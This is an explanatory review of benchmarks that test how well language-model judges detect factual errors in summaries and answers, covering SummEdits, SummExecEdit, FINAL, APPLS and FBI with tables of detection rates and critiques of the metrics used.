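Many labels in older collections of human-marked summaries turned out to be wrong, so Laban and colleagues looked for a cheaper and more reliable way to label. An annotator first reads a document and a summary of it (the seed summary), and discards the summary if it has any flaw. About 58% of the seeds passed. ChatGPT then writes many lightly edited versions of each remaining seed, some of which change the facts. The same annotator labels each version as consistent, inconsistent or borderline. This is quick because the annotator already knows the document and only has to consider the words that changed.

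In one seed summary, the European Commission's staff were "forced to delete" TikTok from their work devices. A harmless edit changed this to "instructed to remove", and a harmful one changed it to "not required to delete".

The collection covers ten domains: news, podcasts, US bills, chat messages, meetings, scenes from Shakespeare, research abstracts, company earnings calls, and sales calls and sales emails that ChatGPT invented. It has 6,348 edited summaries, of which 37% are consistent. Annotation cost about $300 per domain, compared with an estimated $6,000 for labelling generated summaries in the usual way. Annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.82 over all three labels and 0.92 after the researchers removed every borderline case. Removing those cases gives cleaner labels but an easier test, since a judge in ordinary use has to assess borderline summaries too.

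With one zero-shot prompt for every model, most scores were low:

| Judge | Balanced accuracy on SummEdits |
|---|---|
| People (estimate) | 90.9% |
| GPT-4, also given the seed summary | 88.9% |
| GPT-4 | 82.4% |
| ChatGPT | 71.3% |
| PaLM 2 | 69.0% |
| QAFactEval (not a prompted judge) | 65.7% |
| Bard | 63.7% |
| Claude 1.3 | 59.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 56.1% |

GPT-4 scored 8.5 points below people, which Laban and colleagues took as a gap in the ability to reason about facts. But the comparison favours people. The human estimate comes from summaries that more than one annotator had labelled, and every annotator had checked the seed summary before seeing the edits, so they knew a correct version that GPT-4 had not seen. When GPT-4 also received the seed summary, it scored within two points of people. Nobody measured how well people do when, like the judge, they have only the document and one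 unfamiliar summary.

The seed summary helped most where the document was hard to search. It raised GPT-4's score from 84.6% to 96.6% on Shakespeare and from 71.1% to 85.5% on US bills, GPT-4's worst domain. Once GPT-4 could see which words had changed, it usually judged the change correctly. Much of its difficulty was working out which statements in the summary to doubt and where in the document to check them.

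### Types and numbers of errors

Laban and colleagues used GPT-4 to label each inconsistent summary with the types of edit that made it wrong. GPT-4's balanced accuracy as a judge was 92.7% for summaries with an inserted negation and 87.0% for those with an invented fact. It was lower for altered names or phrases (82.2%) and for words replaced by their opposites (81.3%). Most other models also scored highest on negations.

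Specificity depends only on the accurate summaries. If each error type was compared with the same accurate summaries, these differences in balanced accuracy come entirely from differences in sensitivity that are twice as large. The 11.4-point difference between negations and opposites would then mean that GPT-4 caught about 23 percentage points more of the negations than of the opposites.

Many of the inconsistent summaries contained more than one type of error. The four types occurred in 78%, 48%, 22% and 18% of them, or about 1.7 types per summary. GPT-4 scored 81.0% on summaries with one type of error and 94.3% on those with all four, as one would expect if each additional error gives the judge another chance to detect the inconsistency. The overall figure of 82.4% therefore slightly overstates how well GPT-4 notices a single small error. Even summaries with one type of error could contain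 several edits of that type.

### Edits that change one phrase

For SummExecEdit, Thorat and colleagues wanted single errors that were harder to spot. When a model rewrites a whole summary, it can change things in several places. An executable edit prevents this. The model returns a phrase copied exactly from the summary, a replacement for it, and a sentence explaining why the new version is wrong. A program then makes the replacement and leaves everything else alone. For the council summary, a model might return:

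- **Original text:** after a storm damaged the roofs
- **Replacement:** after an inspection condemned the roofs
- **Explanation:** The report says that a storm damaged the roofs, but the summary says that an inspection condemned them.

In a pilot, two of the researchers compared executable edits with ordinary rewriting, without knowing which was which. They applied four conditions in turn, so each row of the table counts only the edits that met its condition and all those above it.

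| Share of edits that were | Claude 3 Opus, executable | Claude 3 Opus, rewritten | GPT-4 Turbo, executable | GPT-4 Turbo, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confined to one element | 92% | 97% | 87% | 90% |
| Also factually wrong | 85% | 88% | 81% | 81% |
| Also subtle | 49% | 32% | 46% | 23% |
| Also well explained | 49% | 30% | 44% | 21% |

Executable edits were much more likely to be subtle than ordinary rewriting, perhaps because the model could focus on one phrase and had to explain the error. The two researchers agreed only moderately on what counted as subtle, with a kappa of 0.61. Executable edits were no more precise than ordinary rewriting and no more likely to be wrong.

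The full collection has 2,121 summaries with executable edits by these two models, plus 2,120 accurate edited summaries from SummEdits. It has two weaknesses. In the pilot, 6 to 8% of the edits confined to one element did not make the summary wrong, and Thorat and colleagues do not report checking the full set by hand. A perfect judge might therefore appear to miss a similar share. The accurate edits also came from a different model and method, which may have left clues in the wording. Neither weakness comes close to explaining the results.

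The halves of the collection are almost exactly equal in size, so a judge's accuracy is very nearly the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Thorat and colleagues report accuracy and sensitivity, from which specificity can be calculated.

| Judge | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
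| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.20 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest accuracy of the 22 models. The paper's conclusion instead credits Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 73%, but the results table has no entry for that model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached its accuracy by rarely flagging summaries as inconsistent, and it missed 46% of the errors. GPT-4o missed 27% with almost the same accuracy. Choosing a judge by accuracy alone would have meant picking a model that caught fewer errors than ten of the others. Newer models didn't always catch more errors. Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 43%, while its predecessor, Gemini 1.5 Flash, caught 56%.

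All 22 models accepted the same 60 wrong summaries. Thorat and colleagues read these and found mostly details with no basis in the document, wrong inferences from it, and slight shifts of meaning.

### Explaining the error

Thorat and colleagues also asked each judge to say what was wrong. GPT-4o compared each explanation with the one written when the edit was made, and gave it 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong. Its marks correlated at 0.83 with the researchers' own. The joint score for a wrong summary is the explanation's mark if the judge flagged the summary, and 0 if it didn't. Claude 3 Opus had the highest average joint score, 0.49. It flagged 67% of the wrong summaries, and its explanations for those averaged 0.73.

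The researchers sorted 350 faulty explanations by their first fault. Of these, 45.4% cited an unrelated part of the summary or document, 28.9% identified the real error but added irrelevant material, 15.4% cited details the summary had left out, and 10.3% were vague. An ordinary yes-or-no test counts a judge as correct even when it flags the wrong phrase, so sensitivity overstates how often judges notice the planted error.

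In a second test, the prompt stated that every summary contained an error and asked the judges only to explain it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average mark on the wrong summaries was 0.71, compared with a joint score of 0.37 when it also had to decide whether there was an error. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.68 and 0.46. So Claude 3.5 Sonnet could identify many of the errors it had missed. The first prompt required the verdict before the explanation, and the model seems to have given its verdict too readily.

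### Listing every error

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show whether a judge found one error or all of them. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, therefore asked judges to describe each inconsistency in a sentence. Their benchmark, FINAL, contains 1,405 summaries with 2,131 errors, and about 45% of the summaries have more than one. Unlike the errors in SummEdits, these are real mistakes by summarisation models.

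The researchers began with an earlier collection in which people had explained what was wrong with each summary. They split the explanations into single errors, asked GPT-4o to suggest any that people had missed, and checked its suggestions by hand. This raised the number of known errors from 1,627 to 2,131, and 128 of the 500 summaries that people had marked as consistent turned out to contain errors. GPT-4o was also one of the four judges tested, and it probably has a slight advantage because the list includes errors it found.

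Precision is the share of the judge's reported errors that are real. Recall is the share of real errors that the judge reports. It is like sensitivity, but counts errors instead of summaries. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. Each cell in the table gives precision, recall and F1, in that order.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 405B |
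|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0.70, 0.35, 0.47 | 0.78, 0.26, 0.40 | 0.46, 0.49, 0.48 | 0.50, 0.53, 0.51 |
| Worked examples | 0.59, 0.56, 0.57 | 0.74, 0.44, 0.56 | 0.66, 0.39, 0.49 | 0.57, 0.48, 0.52 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.68, 0.51, 0.59 | 0.66, 0.67, 0.67 | 0.62, 0.54, 0.57 | 0.59, 0.54, 0.56 |
| Claim by claim | 0.66, 0.52, 0.58 | 0.63, 0.60, 0.62 | 0.69, 0.30, 0.42 | 0.67, 0.49, 0.57 |
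| Verdict first, then reasoning and list | 0.76, 0.41, 0.54 | 0.76, 0.51, 0.61 | 0.76, 0.39, 0.52 | 0.76, 0.38, 0.51 |

The best combination, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with step-by-step reasoning, still missed a third of the errors, and a third of the errors it reported weren't real. Without reasoning, it missed 74% of the errors. This is consistent with its result on SummExecEdit, where it also had to answer without reasoning first and missed nearly half of the errors.

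Peisakhovsky and colleagues found that models did worse on average when they checked a summary claim by claim than when they reasoned about it as a whole (an F1 of 0.55 against 0.60), and concluded that it is better to let a model reason freely. Most of the difference comes from Gemini, whose F1 was 0.42 claim by claim and 0.57 on the whole summary. For GPT-4o and Llama, the two methods were within 0.01 of each other. This is good evidence that splitting a summary into claims does not automatically improve results, but only weak evidence that it makes them worse.

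Splitting also creates extra work because one error can appear in several claims, and the model then has to merge the duplicates. Suppose a summary says that the government presented new measures to stabilise prices, when it was the central bank that did. The split produces one claim that the government made a presentation and another that it introduced new measures.

Every judge missed more errors when asked first for a verdict on the whole summary. Once a judge had called a summary consistent, it did not go on to check for individual errors. Peisakhovsky and colleagues also tried asking only for a list of errors and counting a summary as inconsistent if any were listed. This classified summaries better than asking directly whether they were consistent, catching more errors but also raising more false alarms. Having to list every error may make the model check the summary more thoroughly.

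Telling the judges that a summary contained errors hardly helped on FINAL. Average recall rose from 0.57 to 0.58, and precision fell. On SummExecEdit, the same information nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score. The results probably differ because the judges on FINAL already reasoned step by step, so they were no longer missing errors by answering too quickly.

### Why judges miss errors

Peisakhovsky and colleagues examined 150 missed errors from each of four judges. For every judge, the most common kind was an added detail that is true but not in the source. For example, a summary might correctly name the asteroid Ryugu when the source says only that a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid. The researchers suspected that judges accepted such details because they had learned them in training. To test this, annotators replaced the true details with similar but false ones, such as the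 name of a different asteroid, and the judge detected 88.1% of the altered versions. The judge had missed all of the original errors, so it would have caught some on a second run even without the changes, but chance is unlikely to explain much of the rise.

An invented detail that is factually false is easier to catch than a true one that the source doesn't support, and experimenters usually plant false ones. A judge that catches most planted additions may therefore still accept many of the unsupported additions in real summaries. Whether this matters depends on how the summary is used. Someone checking medical notes may need every statement to come from the record, while the reader of a news summary may not mind an accurate extra detail.

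Two causes stood out in a sample of 100 false alarms per judge: judges failed to recognize that a statement followed from the source, or they flagged omissions even though the prompt told them to check only the statements in the summary. Thorat and colleagues' judges also flagged omissions, as ChatGPT had in 2023.

### Newer models

Very few published results show how 2026 models do on these collections. The best available come from *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026), which studies how the wording of a checklist affects a judge's strictness. Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged a sample of 146 summaries from the chat and meeting domains of SummEdits, half of them consistent with their sources. It either gave a plain verdict or answered a checklist of yes-or-no questions, in which a single "no" fails the summary.

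| Prompt | Errors caught | Accurate summaries passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain verdict | 76.0% | 91.1% | 83.6% |
| 3 checks | 77.4% | 86.3% | 81.9% |
| 6 checks | 80.8% | 79.5% | 80.2% |
| 10 checks | 83.6% | 76.7% | 80.2% |

Sonnet 5.5, released more than three years after GPT-4, missed about a quarter of the errors when it gave a plain verdict. GPT-4 had scored 82.9% and 80.4% in these two domains, and people had scored 89.4% and 90.7%. At face value, Sonnet 5.5 scored about two points higher than GPT-4 and six or seven points lower than people.

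The sample is too small to support that ranking. With 73 summaries of each kind, chance could move the balanced accuracy by about six points in either direction, so Sonnet 5.5 may be no better than GPT-4 on this task, or it may be almost as good as people. The human figure comes from annotators who knew the seed summary, and even they didn't always match the labels, so a judge that made no mistakes might still score well below 100%. Sonnet 5.5 also judged the summaries in batches, which may have lowered its accuracy compared with judging them one at a time. Models probably still do worse than people when giving a quick yes-or-no verdict, but this result comes from one model and one small test.

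Longer checklists made the judge stricter but no better at telling wrong summaries from accurate ones. Each added question gives the judge another reason to fail a summary, whether or not the summary is wrong. With ten checks instead of a plain verdict, the judge caught an additional 7.6% of the wrong summaries but also rejected an additional 14.4% of the accurate ones. If one summary in ten were wrong, the ten checks would add about 17 false alarms for each additional wrong summary caught.

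Human labels helped more. On the 100 summaries set aside for evaluation, a ten-question checklist caught 79.6% of errors and passed 72.5% of accurate summaries. Asgari and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5.5 revise the checklist using 46 other human-labeled summaries, and the figures rose to 81.6% and 78.4%. When Opus next reviewed the checklist without labels, it tightened the wording, and the share of accurate summaries that passed fell to 54.9%.

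No comparable 2026 scores seem to exist for SummExecEdit or FINAL. The published results for SummExecEdit stop at models from early 2025, and those for FINAL stop at models from late 2024. For BUMP, a set of minimal pairs collected by Ma and colleagues, there seem to be no scores for prompted judges from any year. Such scores would be useful because many of BUMP's errors are like the wrong figure in the council example. In one pair, the article describes a haul of drugs worth more than $105 million and another that weighed nearly 250 kilograms, and the edited summary values the first at $250 million. To catch this, a judge has to notice that the 250 in the article is a weight and belongs to a different haul.

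## Tests of whether ratings fall as errors are added

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't distinguish a summary with one wrong date from a summary with ten wrong facts, but a rating should. On a scale from 0 to 100, a judge could take off a few points for the date and most of the points for the ten errors. Experimenters test this by adding errors to a text in stages and recording the rating each time. Gabriel and colleagues did this with older metrics in *GO FIGURE*, and later researchers did it with prompted judges. The judges' ratings generally fall as errors are added, but it is much less clear that they fall at the first error.

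### Medical summaries in plain language

In *APPLS*, Guo, August and colleagues (2024) tested 14 ways of evaluating summaries that explain medical research to the public. They used 6,311 pairs from CELLS, a collection that matches abstracts from 12 biomedical journals with plain-language summaries by the researchers or other experts.

The researchers built a "candidate summary" for each abstract and added errors to that rather than to the human-written summary. Conventional metrics use the human-written summary as the reference, and a lightly edited copy would be unrealistically close to it. To build each candidate, a program tried every combination of the abstract's sentences and kept the one that most resembled the human-written summary. A translation system then turned the result into German and back into English to vary the wording. The average candidate summary had five sentences and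 134 words.

The translation step damaged some of the facts. Two annotators with biology degrees compared 100 passages before and after translation, and in 17% of their ratings they disagreed that the new version was faithful to the old one. The paper's appendix describes these passages as single sentences. If 17% of sentences have a fault, and the faults occur independently, a five-sentence summary has a 61% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.83⁵). Translation seems to have damaged one of the paper's own examples. Before any error was planted, the text states that the coronavirus had infected over 59 million people and "killed more than one of them". A simplified version of the same passage gives 1.39 million deaths.

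A judge may therefore have taken points off before the experiment began, so the test is a poor measure of how judges react to a first error. It can still show whether ratings keep falling as more errors are added.

Guo and colleagues made five kinds of change that bear on accuracy:

| Change | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Add between 1 and 5 to a number | 59 million infected → 64 million infected |
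| Entity | Replace a medical term with a related one | SARS-CoV-2 → canine adenovirus |
| Verb, opposite meaning | Replace a verb with an antonym | killed → saved |
| Verb, same meaning | Replace a verb with a synonym | killed → stamped out |
| Negation | Negate a sentence | has infected → hasn't infected |

The synonyms are a control, since a good judge should lower its ratings less for them than for the antonyms. To replace entities, a program searched a large medical vocabulary for a term that contradicted the original sentence but still read naturally.

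The dose is the share of possible changes that the program made. At 50% it changed half of the numbers or negated half of the sentences, and at 100% it changed all of them. This makes doses hard to compare across error types. In a summary with five sentences and one number, a full dose of negation produces five false statements, while a full dose of number changes produces one. Adding three to a number also matters more when it turns 2 clinical trials into 5 than when it turns 1,250 patients into 1,253. If ratings drop steeply for negations and hardly at all for numbers, the difference may partly reflect how much damage each change did.

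### How GPT-4's ratings responded

The prompted judge was the June 2023 version of GPT-4. It read the abstract and the candidate summary, then rated the summary from 0 to 100 for informativeness, simplicity, coherence and faithfulness. Guo and colleagues tried three prompts. The first asked about one criterion at a time, the second asked for all four ratings together, and the third also asked for an explanation along with the four ratings.

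With all three prompts, GPT-4's ratings responded to the changes that made summaries less faithful. Entity swaps affected the ratings more clearly when the prompt listed all four criteria. This is a little surprising, because a judge might be expected to do better with only one thing to rate. One possible reason is that the prompt's definition of informativeness also warned against hallucinations, so the full list contained two warnings about errors instead of one.

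Entity swaps of this kind are not especially hard to detect with other methods. *PlainQAFact* (2025) applied the same procedure to CELLS and tested a metric that uses Llama 3.1 to extract answers from the summary and then checks them. The metric had an ROC AUC of 90.2% on the entity swaps and 93.8% on errors written by GPT-4o. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance.

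Asking GPT-4 for explanations made little difference, and Guo and colleagues concluded that explanations are not essential. But their prompt told the model to assign a score and then explain it, so the explanation couldn't improve the score. The result is therefore compatible with Peisakhovsky and colleagues' finding that judges catch more errors when they reason first.

None of the eight conventional metrics, which included ROUGE, BERTScore and a question-answering metric, detected number swaps. This finding does not cover GPT-4, because Guo and colleagues published its ratings as graphs and did not discuss separately how number swaps affected them.

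GPT-3 did badly in an earlier round of the experiment, where the researchers used it as the judge, once with the human-written summary for comparison and once without. They estimated that changing every number in a summary moved GPT-3's overall rating by less than half a point out of 100, and in one of the two versions the rating went up. Negating every sentence lowered it by about 19 points without the human-written summary and 22 with it. GPT-3 also made little distinction between harmful and harmless verb changes. Replacing verbs with antonyms lowered the rating by 6 and 8 points, and replacing them with synonyms lowered it by 4 and 11. GPT-3 is an old model, and these were overall ratings rather than ratings of faithfulness, so current judges may well do much better. Still, the result shows that a judge can respond strongly to one type of error and hardly at all to another, which an average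 over all types would hide.

A judge whose average rating falls steadily as errors are added may be good at recognizing a summary full of errors but close to useless for finding a single one. Suppose a judge's average rating falls in a straight line from 90 to 70 as a program introduces five errors, one in each sentence, so that each error lowers the average by only four points. Suppose also that ratings of summaries with the same number of errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, because some summaries are clearer than others and the judge isn't perfectly consistent. A randomly chosen summary with one error then has a 61% chance of scoring below a randomly chosen accurate one, compared with 50% for guessing. For a summary with all five errors, the chance is 92%.

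### Answers at five levels of accuracy

In experiments first presented in 2025, Gharsallah and colleagues measured how ratings changed as errors were added in smaller steps. They used answers to questions instead of summaries. They selected 100 questions with answers between 250 and 700 characters long from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches with answers mostly taken from Wikipedia. They then made five versions of each answer, 500 texts in all.

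The first version, A0, is an accurate paraphrase by a language model. To make the other four, a program finds the phrases in A0 that carry facts and drops any that share words with the question. A model ranks the rest by importance, and the program keeps the top portion, such as 80%. It divides these into four groups, each mixing major and minor facts. A language model replaces the first group with plausible but wrong alternatives to make A1. It replaces the second group as well to make A2, and so on. In A4, only about a fifth of the facts are still correct.

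One of the questions asks from whom the United States won its independence. The answer describes the Fourth of July holiday, and the versions accumulate these errors:

| Version | Main errors added |
|---|---|
| A0 | None |
| A1 | Congress adopted the Declaration of Independence on August 5, 1776 |
| A2 | The year was 1781 |
| A3 | The holiday is an unofficial event; Congress had voted for independence on August 2 |
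| A4 | The colonies had been under Spanish rule; the new nation's name was the "United States of the Colonies" |

Because the errors accumulate, each version should get a lower rating than the one before, but the size of the first step varies a lot between questions. In this example, A1 has one wrong date, and the answer to the question (the British) stays right until A4. Another question asks who wrote the song "Jeanie with the Light Brown Hair", and A1 already names the wrong songwriter. It then describes how "Foster", the real songwriter, composed the song, so a careful reader could tell from the text alone that something is wrong. In an answer about the US Senate, one of the two changes in A1 turns "264 times" into "approximately 264 times", which isn't an error. Gharsallah and colleagues acknowledge that some edits preserve the core meaning and that others create contradictions, but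 they don't know how common either problem is.

A human expert wrote a second set of five versions for 20 of the questions, to test whether the model's errors were as good as an expert's. Two evaluators saw the expert's version and the model's version side by side, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that better fitted the intended level of accuracy. They could also accept or reject both. Most comparisons were ties, but in many of these one evaluator had a preference. Among the 80 pairs that contained errors, both evaluators accepted both versions in 32, while in another 34 one evaluator accepted both and the other preferred one. The evaluators' choices agreed hardly better than chance, with a kappa of 0.11. This could mean that the two kinds of error are so alike that any preference is arbitrary, or that the task was unclear. The comparisons give no sign that the expert's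 errors were better.

Six open-weight models then acted as judges. Each received the question, one version of the answer and a correct reference answer, wrote feedback, and gave a rating from 1 to 5. This should be easier than judging a summary. The judge doesn't have to search a long source for the relevant passage, because the reference answer is a short paragraph that covers the same facts in nearly the same order. Many of the facts are also well known, so a judge might recognize a wrong date for the Declaration of Independence without looking at the reference. However, the models were fairly small (4 to 70 billion parameters), and Gharsallah and colleagues did not test models that reason at length before answering.

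### Ratings compared with claim-splitting pipelines

The researchers also tested two claim-splitting pipelines. One was the factual correctness score in RAGAS, a popular toolkit for evaluating systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. RAGAS uses a language model, here GPT-4o-mini, to split the answer and the reference into single claims and compare them. The other was the researchers' own cheaper variant, in which a language model splits the text and a small entailment model decides whether each claim follows.

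The next table gives the correlation between the error level (0 to 4) and the score. A perfect result is −1, since the score should fall as the level rises.

| Method | Model | Pearson | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Prompted judge | Phi-4 14B | −0.74 | −0.81 |
| Prompted judge | Gemma 3 4B | −0.63 | −0.79 |
| Prompted judge | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | −0.71 | −0.76 |
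| Prompted judge | Qwen2.5 7B | −0.63 | −0.72 |
| Prompted judge | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| RAGAS | GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Splitting plus entailment | Gemma 3 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| Splitting plus entailment | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |

Every pipeline did better than every judge. The fairest comparison is between the two uses of Llama 3.3 70B. Its tau was −0.86 as a judge and −0.94 in a pipeline, where it only split the text and the entailment model made the decisions. The confidence intervals don't overlap. Gharsallah and colleagues conclude that the pipelines are much better at detecting factual errors and that the design of the method matters more than the size of the model.

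The pipelines' scores clearly followed the level of error more closely, but this doesn't show that the pipelines detected more errors, because the way they calculate scores also gave them an advantage. Suppose a pipeline splits the two-sentence council summary into five claims: the vote was on 12 May, the amount was £4.2 million, the money was for repairs to three schools, head teachers had asked for it, and a storm had damaged the roofs. If the amount is wrong, the reference supports four of the summary's five claims, and the summary contains four of the reference's five, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8. A second wrong claim lowers F1 to 0.6, a third to 0.4 and a fourth to 0.2.

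A pipeline's score is essentially a count of correct facts, which is what the experimenters varied. RAGAS's average score fell steadily from 1 to about 0.2, matching the one-fifth of facts that were still correct in A4.

The judges had different instructions, which reserved a 5 for an entirely accurate answer and a 4 for one with only slight imprecision. A mostly correct answer with "some inaccuracies" deserved a 3, one with "multiple factual inaccuracies" a 2, and one that was mostly wrong a 1. A judge that noticed every error and followed these instructions could reasonably rate the five versions 5, 3, 2, 2 and 2, but it would lose credit for not putting the last three in order.

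The pipelines' advantage is therefore good evidence for using them to measure how much of a text is wrong. It is weaker evidence that they notice a single error, and it doesn't contradict Peisakhovsky and colleagues, whose judges were no better at finding real errors in summaries when they checked claim by claim. A count also gives every claim the same weight, so a wrong sum of money lowers the score by the same amount as a wrong description of the weather. In a long text, one error hardly changes the score. With 20 claims instead of five, one wrong claim lowers F1 only to 0.95, and a pipeline that mishandles one claim in an accurate text will produce the same score.

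### How a strong correlation can hide a missed error

A tau of −0.86 doesn't necessarily mean that the judge noticed nearly every error. Suppose a judge rates the five versions of an answer 5, 5, 4, 2 and 2. The first error didn't lower the rating, so the judge gave full marks to a wrong answer.

Five versions make ten pairs. In eight of them, the version with more errors has the lower rating. The other two pairs are ties: A0 with A1, and A3 with A4. No pair is in the wrong order. Kendall's tau-b, the usual variant for data with ties, is

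(pairs where the rating rises with the level of error − pairs where it falls) / √(pairs not tied on level × pairs not tied on rating)

which here is (0 − 8)/√(10 × 8), or −0.89. That is stronger than the result for any of the six judges, although this imaginary judge completely missed the small error.

The following table compares four patterns of ratings.

| Ratings of A0 to A4 | Pairs in the right order | Ties | Tau-b | Notices the first error? |
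|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 10 | 0 | −1.00 | Yes |
| 5, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 9 | 1 | −0.95 | No |
| 5, 5, 4, 2, 2 | 8 | 2 | −0.89 | No |
| 5, 3, 2, 2, 2 | 7 | 3 | −0.84 | Yes |

Someone choosing a judge by tau would prefer the second or third pattern to the fourth, and so would choose a judge that misses the first error every time. Pearson correlation has the same problem, since it is −0.94 for the third pattern and −0.85 for the fourth. The large differences dominate both statistics, as they do in correlations between judges and people.

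This is a serious limitation for anyone interested in small errors, because most of the wrong summaries a judge rates in practice may resemble A1, and a summariser that gets 80% of its facts wrong can be identified without a judge.

The published taus probably also overstate how well the judges perform. For all nine methods, tau is stronger than the Pearson correlation, most likely because Gharsallah and colleagues calculated tau separately for each question and averaged the results, but calculated the Pearson correlation over all 500 texts together. If so, tau has the same weakness as BUMP's consistency score, because it doesn't fall when a judge rates an accurate answer to one question below a wrong answer to another.

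Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically to grade texts against written criteria, had a respectable correlation (tau = −0.70) even though its ratings were poor. Its average rating changed little from one level to the next, and it often marked down accurate answers or failed to penalise wrong ones.

More useful figures would be the share of questions for which A1 got a lower rating than A0 and the share of accurate answers that got less than full marks. These would be close to a sensitivity and a false-alarm rate for small errors. The researchers have published their texts and code, so anyone could use them to test a newer judge and report both figures.

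### Unsteady ratings and newer judges

Ratings can also follow an overall trend without responding reliably to each step. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) describes a test that used missing content rather than false content. The experimenters rebuilt summaries one sentence at a time and checked whether the ratings rose as each summary became more complete. With Llama 3.3 70B, the best open judge in the previous experiment, the ratings rose overall, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.58 depending on the quality being rated. But a separate measure of how steadily they rose never exceeded 0.13, which the paper attributes to noise. Missing sentences aren't factual errors, so the test doesn't directly show how the model responds to wrong dates or sums.

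Tests of newer judges have mostly used large changes. In *SLS-Bench* (2026), a collection of summaries of computer-system failures, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare each summary with a reference. To check these judges, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 reword all 90 reference summaries without changing the meaning. They also had a language model change the meaning while keeping the structure and as many of the words as possible. The reworded summaries averaged 0.99 out of 1, and those with altered meaning averaged 0.17.

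These judges accepted substantial rewording and rejected familiar wording with a different meaning, so they were clearly not matching words. GPT-3 largely failed to make this distinction between synonyms and antonyms. But the test covers only two levels of error, none and a very large amount. It doesn't include a summary with a single wrong timestamp, which could score anywhere between 0.17 and 0.99.

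## Experiments that change what the judge is shown

A judge given the corrupted council summary without the newspaper report may flag £2.4 million as too little for three schools, but it can't check the figure. With the report, it can. If it is given an accurate summary for comparison, it only has to detect that two sentences differ. The same model can therefore have very different miss rates depending on what it is shown. The claim that judges miss more than half of planted errors comes from an experiment with no source documents.

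### Judging answers from memory

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) introduces a collection called FBI. GPT-4 Turbo answered a varied set of questions and instructions, then rewrote its answers to include 22 kinds of error. Graduate students checked every rewrite. Of the 2,400 rewritten answers, only 483 contain what the researchers class as factual errors. Another 516 are harmless, and the rest have problems such as bad grammar, ignored instructions or wrong calculations.

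The reported miss rate of over 50% is an average across all these kinds of error, and the rate varies greatly between them. When GPT-4 Turbo gave only a score, it failed to mark down 89% of the answers with spelling mistakes but 22% of those with faulty reasoning.

The factual questions test general knowledge, such as what a capacitor does in an electrical circuit. The judge has no document to consult, so it has to rely on what it learned in training. Doddapaneni and colleagues tested it in three ways:

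- **Rating one answer.** The judge rates the original and the corrupted answer separately. It misses the error if the corrupted answer doesn't get a lower score.
- **Choosing between two.** The judge sees both answers and picks the better one or calls them equal. It does this twice, with the order swapped, and misses the error unless it picks the original both times.
- **Rating with a reference.** The judge rates the corrupted answer with the original beside it as a reference. It misses the error only if it gives a perfect 10.

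GPT-4 Turbo missed 54 to 76% of factual errors when rating one answer, depending on the prompt, and 42 to 63% when choosing between two. When given a reference, it missed 11%. The next table breaks down the results for the prompt with the fewest missed factual errors in each set-up.

| Change to the answer | Rating one answer | Choosing between two | Rating with a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact replaced by a related one (electricity → magnetism) | 51% | 39% | 1% |
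| Name replaced (Poland → London) | 51% | 28% | 9% |
| Wrong fact added | 56% | 36% | 3% |
| Number changed (1987 → 1887) | 59% | 40% | 8% |
| Fact negated | 46% | 27% | 0% |
| Fact removed | 64% | 87% | 52% |
| All | 54% | 42% | 11% |

Removing a fact makes an answer less complete but not false, so a judge of factual consistency should usually accept it. Without those cases, the miss rates in the bottom row fall to about 52%, 35% and 4%. Judging from memory still left about half of the false statements unpenalized.

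Some of the failures in the middle column are also less serious than they look. With this prompt, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the corrupted answer in both orders in only 2 of 483 pairs. In 128 pairs its verdict changed with the order of the answers, so it may have noticed the error in one order but failed to act on it in the other.

### Errors in the explanation but not in the score

A judge can also notice an error and still give the same score. Doddapaneni and colleagues took the factual errors that GPT-4 Turbo had missed when rating one answer at a time, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo check whether GPT-4 Turbo's explanations mentioned any mistake.

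With the plain prompt, counting errors as caught when the judge's explanation mentioned a mistake added only 21 to those already caught, and the miss rate fell from 54% to 50%. Another prompt told the judge to look specifically for invented content. Its miss rate had seemed much worse, at 74%, but the judge's explanations mentioned a mistake in 111 of the missed cases, and counting those as caught lowers the rate to 51%. The more specific prompt seems to have changed how the judge scored the mistakes it noticed, but hardly changed how many it noticed.

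The researchers' conclusion that explanations help only marginally is true of the plain prompt, but with the more specific prompt, explanations recovered nearly a third of the missed errors. The true share may be lower, because GPT-3.5 Turbo looked for any reported mistake, not specifically the planted one.

Some scores probably stayed the same because the scales were coarse. The two prompts with grading rubrics, which missed 73% and 76% of factual errors, used a scale from 1 to 3. A long answer with one wrong date could reasonably stay at 3. Widening the scale to five points helped slightly.

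### What a reference does to false alarms

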